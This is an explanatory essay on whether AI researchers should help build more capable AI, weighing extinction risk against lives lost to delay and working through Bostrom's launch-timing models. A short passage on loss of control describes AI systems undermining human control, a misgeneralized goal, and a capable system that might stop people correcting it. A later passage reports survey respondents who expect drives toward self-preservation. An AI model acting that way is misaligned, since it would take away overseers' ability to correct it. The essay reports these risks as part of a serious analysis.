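# Should AI researchers help build more capable AI? Their moral obligations and the costs of delay

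## What choice do AI researchers face?

AI researchers disagree about whether they should help make AI more capable. Some refuse or quit this work because they think it could lead to human extinction. Their critics reply that AI could save many lives, so any delay means that some people die who could have been saved, and that others will do the work anyway. The dispute is partly about how dangerous AI will be, and partly about older ethical questions concerning harmful work that someone else would otherwise do.

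For an individual, the choice often comes as a job offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised for a research engineer to join the pre-training team "responsible for developing the next generation of large language models". A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing, and pre-training is the first stage of that learning. In the same advert, Anthropic describes its aim as AI that is safe and beneficial. Suppose a qualified engineer believes that some later model could kill everyone. Taking the job would mean improving the systems the engineer fears, though if the engineer declined, the post would probably go to the next applicant.

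Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced a version of this choice before the company existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls moving from biology to AI in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, but soon seeing serious risks as well, which raised "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Amodei concluded that developers change the odds of disaster by how carefully they train, test and restrain their systems, so how people build AI matters as well as whether they build it. Amodei still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. If Anthropic no longer believed that safe AI was possible, Amodei writes, it would stop. Amodei has an obvious stake in this answer, and people who refuse the work dispute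 all of it except the benefits.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. The central example is designing and carrying out larger training runs. Much of this work happens at frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Which companies qualify changes over time. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic in August 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. The guide argued at that time that building bigger models with more data and computing power did most to bring powerful AI closer. Adapting a finished model or building products on it did less, although good products attract the investment that pays for the next model.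 By this reasoning, a marketing or fundraising job can also speed up AI, and 80,000 Hours judged that the great majority of jobs at frontier companies do.

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. It includes alignment, which tries to give a system the goals its developers want it to have, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Safety research needs different evidence from mainstream AI research. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to establish what nobody can make it do. A system that passes 99.9% of its tests is therefore a success for mainstream research, but alignment researchers are more interested in the 0.1% it failed.

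Work can fit both definitions, because one depends on its effect and the other on its purpose. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers regard the method as an alignment technique, and it has made models easier to control. It has also made them far more useful and so, as 80,000 Hours notes, has arguably sped up the whole field. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that safety techniques that give people fine control over an AI system also plausibly raise the risk of catastrophe through misuse, because malicious people can use that control too.

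People disagree about how much this overlap matters. For *Anonymous advice*, which predates the career guide, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a role that advances capabilities. Eleven replied. One called the distinction between capabilities and safety "so fuzzy as to often not be useful", and expected important safety ideas to come from work now classed as capabilities. Another thought the label a poor guide to whether a project does good or harm, and preferred to ask whether the project removes an obstacle to human-level AI and whether the team will publish it. A third accepted that alignment research sometimes advances capabilities, but still concluded that the first effect of capabilities work is to hasten destruction. The overlap makes some posts hard to classify, but the pre-training post in Anthropic's advert is clearly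 capabilities work, because its whole purpose is to make the next model, whatever safety work happens elsewhere in the company.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe and others do not

Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who fear it speak of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or that people survive but permanently lose any say in their future.

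The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to computing infrastructure or permission to run code and move money. The tendency can arise without malice if developers reward a system for something that only approximates what they want, or if the system draws the wrong lesson from good training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This mistake is harmless in a game, but a more capable system with an equally mistaken goal might be able to stop people from correcting it.

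Sceptics reject one or more of the three conditions. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and wanted it sooner. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the survey is better evidence of which beliefs tend to occur together than of how common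 they are.

In a larger survey from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses this survey as a comparison. The figures are old for a field that changes so quickly. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI meant chatbots in 2024 and was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

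A researcher who thinks of AI as a tool can take the pre-training job without worrying about extinction. The choice is harder for researchers who put the risk at 5%, 16% or 50% and also believe the benefits are real.

### The dilemma

Critics say that a researcher who holds both beliefs and refuses to help is being inconsistent. If refusing slows AI down, they say, the researcher shares responsibility for the delayed benefits. If it doesn't, because others continue the work, refusing achieves nothing. The argument depends on six premises, and a person can accept some and reject others.

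1. The cost premise: advanced AI would bring large benefits, and a delay destroys some of them for good. Someone who dies the year before a cure arrives never gets it. This loss is the cost of delay.
2. The either-or premise: a refusal delays AI or it does not.
3. The responsibility premise: a person whose refusal delays AI shares moral responsibility for the benefits lost.
4. The weighing premise: the safety that the delay buys is worth less than those benefits.
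5. The replacement premise: if a refusal does not delay AI, then others are doing the work and the danger is as great as before.
6. The futility premise: a refusal that leaves the danger as great as before has nothing to justify it.

Together these premises imply that no refusal is justified. Critics often leave out the weighing premise. Without it, the first half of the argument shows only that refusing has downsides, which the refuser has already admitted. A regulator who holds back a promising drug for another year of trials may know that some patients will die waiting and still consistently think the trials are worthwhile.

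The either-or premise is logically true, but it leaves out a question of degree. One engineer's refusal might delay a model by only an hour, so that both the harm from delay and the protection are tiny. The important measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. The replacement premise concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work. It assumes both that someone else would fill the post and that the substitute would be about as quick and careful. The futility premise is purely moral. It rules out the view that some work is wrong to do even when one's own share makes no difference.

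People who fear AI and build it anyway face much the same dilemma in reverse. If taking the job brings AI sooner, the engineer shares responsibility for the added danger. If it doesn't, because the next applicant would have done equally well, it doesn't bring cures sooner either. An engineer who says both "someone else would have done it" and "my work will save lives" is making two different assumptions about what would happen if they turned down the job. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin describes a more visceral form of the complaint, that anyone who accepts that superintelligence may be powerful enough to destroy the world within three years will be shocked to see people who sincerely believe this building it at full speed.

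### Obligation, permission and acts beyond duty

Someone who asks whether refusal is "justified" could be asking whether it is obligatory, permissible, or beyond duty. An act is obligatory if it would be wrong not to do it, and permissible if it is not wrong to do it. Some permissible acts are supererogatory, or beyond duty, which means they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Standard examples are pulling a drowning child out of a shallow pond, which is obligatory, and giving a kidney to a stranger, which is supererogatory.

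Turning down the pre-training job might be obligatory, in which case anyone who accepts it does wrong. It might be admirable but optional, in which case a researcher deserves credit for refusing but no blame for accepting. It might be merely permissible, like turning down a job because of the commute. Or it might be wrong, if researchers have a duty to help build AI.

The second half of the dilemma, about futility, counts against an obligation to refuse, but it does little to show that refusing is wrong, since people are normally free to do pointless things. The first half could show that refusing is wrong if researchers owe their work to the people it would benefit. Few people believe this about careers in general. A gifted chemist is free to become a violinist, even though medicine loses out. A critic of refusal therefore has to explain why it is worse to turn down work out of fear than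 out of love for music. The critic could reply that the violinist only accepts a delay in medicine, whereas some researchers who refuse hope to help delay AI.

Published advice covers most of this range. 80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, but allows exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that builders need "a damn good reason" to go on making something that might kill everyone. At the permissive end, one of the experts in the *Anonymous advice* thought that most people early in their careers who could get a job at a leading AI company, and who liked the work, should probably take it.

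Acting wrongly is also different from deserving blame. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists conditions that philosophers have proposed for blame: the person must be a moral agent, must have caused the outcome, must have known enough and acted freely, and must have done something wrong. It points out that the knowledge condition is hard to meet in innovation, because nobody can foresee much of what a new technology will do. That uncertainty could excuse both an engineer whose model later causes a disaster and a researcher whose refusal to work on AI turns out to have delayed a cure.

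### A person, a company and a state

Companies and governments, like individual engineers, can refuse, and the debate of late 2026 often treated all three together. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the abbreviation SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for a position he opposes. In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, SURA combines three separate claims: that companies which take the dangers of AI seriously have a moral obligation to stop, that their employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or safety, and that countries which take the dangers seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Each claim is meant to hold even if rivals carry on.

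A researcher can decline a post, resign, or speak out. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who feared human extinction, resigned from Anthropic and said so publicly in September 2026. People can also give warnings without resigning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

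A company can halt a training run, which no single employee can do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a frontier company that stops its largest training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if its rivals do not follow. An engineer who resigns cannot make the decision conditional in the same way, since the job may be gone by the time the rivals have decided whether to pause.

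A state can also stop other people from building more capable AI. A law against large training runs binds every company and researcher in the country, including those who see no danger. Because it overrides the choices of people who disagree, it needs a justification that a personal refusal does not. A government is also responsible for its citizens' safety, so it has to consider what would happen to them if a hostile country built the technology first.

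In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for AI risks, with governments, regulators and standards bodies close behind and users moderately responsible at most. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a company's high rating doesn't show how much of the obligation falls on any one of its engineers, who may have little influence.

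The premises of the dilemma can therefore be true of one party and false of another. A company may be able to replace an engineer within weeks, while its rivals would need months to catch up with it and rival countries would need longer still to catch up with its country. The replacement premise then holds for the engineer but fails, at least for a while, for the company and the state. The premise that refusing delays benefits is stronger for the state, since a national ban could hold back far more medicine than one resignation. The claim that someone else will take the job is therefore no objection to a law that forbids the job to everyone, and an engineer in San Francisco can't infer from the claim that China will continue whether turning down the post would make any difference.

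## What would delaying AI cost?

Around 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to describe a world that gives up superintelligence, in which people go on dying of disease, ageing and other causes. At today's death rate, a month's delay in building advanced AI could lead to at most 5.1 million avoidable deaths. The number would be that high only if the AI could prevent every death, including those from car crashes and murders, and if each day's delay in building it made patients wait a full day longer for its benefits.

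Even Bostrom's assumptions fall short of this ceiling. He supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine able to reverse ageing, so that people of every age would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 1 in 1,400 a year. With roughly eight billion people alive, some 16,000 would still die every day, so AI would prevent about nine tenths of today's deaths. Bostrom calls the assumption conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But it depends on very large advances in medicine. Most deaths come from age-related and other medical problems, and an old person cured of one disease often dies of another a few years later. To come close to the ceiling, AI would have to produce treatments for ageing itself.

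### Why Amodei expects cures within a decade

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. By November Amodei was putting it more strongly, saying in a clip quoted in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

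The reasoning comes from an earlier essay, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In that essay, the five to ten years begin with the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei likens to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the 2026 claim they begin now, which seems to imply that such AI is already here or very close. Amodei pictures these systems doing a biologist's whole job, which includes designing experiments, telling people or robots how to carry them out, and inventing new methods, as well as analysing data.

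Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

The forecast therefore depends on the factor of ten, for which Amodei gives several reasons. The same few researchers tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. And many discoveries don't depend on each other, so a larger workforce could pursue them at the same time. Amodei doubts that AI could speed up discovery a hundredfold,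 because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The CRISPR example is more convincing in hindsight than it would have been in 1990, when nobody knew which of the many oddities of bacteria would matter. An AI would have had to guess well or test many of them. The forecast also assumes that a century's worth of progress would be enough to cure most major diseases. Medicine eradicated smallpox in the last century, but Amodei says the average cancer drug still adds only a few months of life. He describes the predictions as guesses and expects many of the details to be wrong.

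### What slows a discovery on its way to patients

Extra researchers help less and less if they are all waiting for the same laboratories, animals and patients. Amodei compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Cells can take weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments or simulations that more accurately predict a drug's effects in people.

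A promising drug then has to go through clinical trials. *AI drug pipeline tracker*, from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, gives typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage on 20 to 100 people over several months, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients, takes up to two years, and looks for signs that the drug works. About a third of drugs pass. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years, and 25% to 30% of drugs pass. If these rates are right, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. AI could save a lot of time by choosing better candidates, since fewer trials would fail, but trials would still have to follow patients for just as long.

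Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a drug extends life by only a few months, researchers need a huge trial to tell its effect from chance. A drug with a dramatic effect needs a smaller trial and gets approved sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could arguably have done it in two. He argues that most of the forecast could still come true if trials took about a year per drug and companies ran many at once.

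This answer works better for some diseases than for others. A vaccine trial during a pandemic gives quick results because many people in the comparison group soon catch the disease. Even a perfectly effective pill to prevent dementia could need years of testing, because the comparison group would take years to develop dementia. Amodei recognises the same problem with drugs against ageing.

Regulation also adds time. Amodei, like many others, thinks that trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy. After approval, companies still have to mass-produce the drug, and health services have to pay for it and deliver it. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly lower global death rates, because new treatments would first have to pass trials and then reach enough people.

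The wait is likely to be longest in poor countries. Amodei puts annual output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and notes that many existing treatments still haven't reached everyone who needs them. Some of the 170,000 people who die each day therefore need a clinic, or money for an existing drug, more than a scientific discovery. AI could help them by making treatment cheaper or their countries richer. Amodei is less confident that AI can do this than that it can invent cures, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatment are harder to overcome with intelligence alone.

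In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make these obstacles central to their view of AI. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials may hold back cures even if AI makes drug discovery much faster, and ask how to speed up trials, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators work.

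If they are right, reforming drug trials might save more lives than getting the next model a month earlier, and governments could start on it while developers slowed down. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing change can gain valuable time, but that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake does damage. Their example is people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

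### What AI has delivered in medicine so far

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those on Sotyktu, an existing pill of the same type. The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

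It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which identified the compound in 2020, used machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein that scientists already knew was a promising target. The company's head of research doesn't like to call zasocitinib an AI drug.

Rentosertib fits the name better. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

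Insilico then tested rentosertib on 71 patients for 12 weeks. The main measure was how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as the smallest that matters to a patient, so the result is promising. But the trial was small, with its patients split between several groups, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that gets worse over years. The investigators called for longer trials with larger and more varied groups of patients from around the world, AJMC reports.

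The next trial is larger and longer, though all 47 of its centres are in China. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 people for a year and should produce its main results around October 2029. AI may have saved Insilico one and a half to three and a half years at the start, but this trial alone will take about three years.

A third drug, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. It is in two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029. Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS, found by Verge Genomics with AI, that got no further than an early trial. Bilodeau also reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but this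 advantage may not last. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe, so success there is weak evidence that it will work.

None of this yet shows that AI is lowering the death rate. Psoriasis is rarely fatal, and rentosertib hasn't completed the trial that could establish whether it works.

These drugs came from specialised tools. Nimbus used simulation and machine learning on chemical compounds, and Insilico used its own software for finding targets and designing molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is also specialised. None of these projects depended on a frontier general model, the kind the pre-training engineer would help build. Delaying the next general model by a month would therefore not hold up rentosertib, which already exists and is waiting only for its trial.

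Amodei's forecast, however, is about general systems that can do all of a biologist's work. A drug now in phase 3 began development years ago, so it can't show what the general models of 2026 will contribute. The drugs in trials are good evidence of how long testing takes, but much weaker evidence of how many cures more capable models would find. They also suggest that it might be possible to keep developing medical AI while delaying general models, though that would be a poor substitute if most of the cures need general models.

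### How to estimate the cost of a delay

A simple formula gives the number of lives lost:

cost = D × s × p × d

D is the number of deaths per day, s is the share of those deaths that AI could prevent, p is the share of a delay in capability that reaches patients, and d is the length of the delay in days. The table shows two calculations for a 30-day delay. The ceiling assumes that AI could prevent every death and that the full delay would reach patients. The illustration uses lower values, chosen only to show how the formula works.

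| Input | Ceiling | Illustration | How well known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, deaths per day | 170,000 | 170,000 | Known approximately |
| s, share AI could prevent | 1 | 0.1 | Unknown |
| p, share of the delay that reaches patients | 1 | 0.5 | Unknown |
| d, days of delay | 30 | 30 | Chosen for the example |
| Cost in lives | 5.1 million | 255,000 | |

The first answer is twenty times the second, and the difference comes entirely from the two inputs that nobody knows. Someone who expects AI to defeat ageing will put s close to 1, while someone who expects it to produce a few good cancer drugs might put it at 0.02.

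The value of s should include only deaths that the delayed AI would prevent and that existing AI and human researchers would not. It also refers to the time when the new treatments are fully in use, which could be many years after the AI arrives. Suppose these treatments would eventually prevent 17,000 deaths a day. If they arrive 30 days late but spread just as fast, the world loses 30 days of their full benefit, or 510,000 lives. The total is the same whether they take two years or twenty to spread, because the delay moves the whole process back by 30 days.

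Long clinical trials therefore don't make a delay harmless. If a five-year trial can't begin until AI has found the drug, then finding the drug a month late means that patients get it a month late, and p is 1. A delay does less harm when something else would have held the treatment up anyway. If AI could design a new therapy in 2030 but hospitals won't have the equipment to give it until 2032, a month's delay in the AI doesn't make patients wait any longer, and p is 0. The argument that organisations change slowly is mainly about p. Slow change reduces the harm from delay if organisations can prepare while they wait for the AI, but reduces it much less if they won't start preparing until the AI arrives.

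The value of p also depends on which work stops. If developers stop training larger models but scientists can keep using existing ones, much medical research will continue, and a month's delay in capability may set medicine back only a week or two.

The same formula applies to shorter and longer delays. With the illustrative values, a delay of one hour means about 350 lives lost. An engineer whose refusal actually delayed a model by an hour would therefore be responsible for a small share of the total, but a huge effect compared with what most people do in their working lives. A year's delay means about 3.1 million lives lost, or 62 million at the ceiling. Amodei expects AI to bring cures within a decade, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, and thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Whether that would be worth millions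 of lives depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much safer the delay would make the technology.

Counting deaths leaves out how much longer people would have lived. The formula gives the same weight to a child who would have lived another 80 years and an 88-year-old who would have lived another two. If AI only cured particular diseases, many of the people it saved would be old and gain a few years each. If it reversed ageing, as Bostrom imagines, each of them might gain centuries, so the same number of deaths would be a far greater loss.

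### Who bears the cost, and what else is lost

Delay harms people who are close to death the most. A healthy 25-year-old will probably still be alive if a cure comes five years late, but many 85-year-olds will not. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have more reason to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour developing it earlier than a policy that weighs everyone's gains equally.

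The argument is strongest for people dying of a disease that AI might cure. It is less certain for the poor. They have the most to gain from a richer world, but new medicines often reach them last, and they could lose their livelihoods to automation before they see any benefit. How much a delay would harm them depends on whether AI companies and governments would share what AI produces.

Delaying AI can harm people without shortening their lives, for example by leaving them in severe depression or extreme poverty for another year. Amodei writes that conditions such as depression, addiction and schizophrenia make life very hard for hundreds of millions of people, and he expects AI to prevent or cure most mental illness. Faster economic growth could also lift people out of poverty and pay for schools and clean water as well as medicine.

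Delay could also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could help governments avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. These benefits are harder to predict than improvements in medicine. Amodei wrote in 2024 that there was no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since hostile governments can use it too. This is partly why some people worry more about which country builds it first than about how soon it arrives. Bostrom adds that systems just short of superintelligence could make biological weapons easier to produce or help to set off a major war. In that case, delay would also save some lives that the formula doesn't count.

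## How much risk would justify waiting?

Whether a delay is justified depends on whether it removes enough danger to outweigh the harm it causes. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but may die while waiting. Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette because nobody has to play roulette, whereas people who give up superintelligence will still die of something else.

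The paper takes a person-affecting view, in which outcomes are judged by how they affect people who exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because eight billion people die, but the loss of the generations who would have followed adds nothing to the harm. An impersonal view also counts the lives those generations would have had. The two views lead to very different conclusions about how long to wait.

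### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cut everyone's chance of dying to 1 in 1,400 a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

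(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. Even at a risk of 90%, the average person could expect 140 more years (a one-in-ten chance of 1,400), which is more than a certain 40.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, from 40 remaining years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases but not ageing should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure both.

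Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer. Launching then raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%, or from 33% to 67% if people gained only 20 years.

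These figures assume that everyone gets the longer life, and one commenter on Bostrom's paper asked why anyone should expect that. If one person in ten received the treatments and the rest still had 40 years left, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If one in a hundred received them, the threshold would be 25%. Even then, the average would make the gamble look better than it is for most people, since 99 in every hundred would risk their lives and gain no extra years.

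### When to launch

Developers can also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe starts at P₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year, so that after t years it is P₀e^(−rt). If r is 0.1, the risk falls by about a tenth of its current level each year. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

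The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and r = 0.1, the gains and losses from waiting balance at a risk of about 19%. Suppose the risk is now 50%. Another year of research would lower it by about 5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and each of them would have had a 50% chance of a very long life, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 10%, another year removes only 1 point of risk and loses about 2.25, so it is better to launch.

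A starting risk of 50% therefore means waiting about 9.5 years, and a starting risk of 20% about 3.5 months. If the risk is already below 19%, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom's appendix gives the same solution in terms of time:

t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Bostrom's published waits differ, at 9.4 years and 8.1 months, because he takes "10% a year" to mean that exactly 10% of the risk disappears each year, which makes r about 0.105. That small change more than doubles the shorter wait because 20% is so close to the threshold. He advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers.

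The level of risk at which to launch depends on how quickly safety research progresses, but not on the initial risk. The table combines Bostrom's waiting times with the launch thresholds that follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
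| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is short if research progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it progresses very slowly, because waiting gains little. Under this model, someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that research will never improve the odds, should launch it today. The model's answer becomes "never" only if the risk is extreme. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the risk is that extreme.

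The model also overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because so many people are young and unlikely to die for decades. Using the real death rate of about 0.8% a year lowers the launch threshold from 19% to between 6% and 7%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait would then be about 11 years rather than a few months, though probably a little less because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. The case for launching within months at a risk of 20% therefore depends largely on the model's assumed death rate.

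### What else changes the wait

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted for as much as a year now. Many people care less about the distant future, which Bostrom represents with a discount rate. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%.

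Improvements in the quality of life mostly favor launching sooner, because people lose more by waiting if each year after the launch would be twice as good. The effect has a limit, though, because a better life is also more worth waiting to secure. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34%.

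Bostrom then assumes that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even though it would not change their life expectancy. Using estimates from health economics of how strongly people dislike such gambles, he finds that people should wait somewhat longer. The next table shows the effect of adding each assumption to the ones above it, when risk falls by 10% a year.

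| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Giving priority to the worst off generally shortens the justified wait. Bostrom argues that this holds for the poor too, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

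One view of fairness favors waiting. If about 70 years is a full life and later years add little, the young are worst off because they haven't had their share, and an early launch could take it from them. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently don't think they have had enough life.

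Medical progress without superintelligence would also make a longer wait easier to justify. Bostrom says that if doctors were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. One commenter on the paper complained that he models the progress of AI safety in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom replied that work on longevity would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, and that although progress had been slow, AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it does, people who want to delay superintelligence have a reason to support specialised medical AI.

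### Move fast, then pause

The simple timing model assumes that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Neither is true, so Bostrom divides the future into two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level or greater abilities. In the second, they have a deployable system but choose to hold it back.

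Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second phase. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once the dangerous system exists, they can examine it directly, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their research. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slow as researchers ran out of easier problems.

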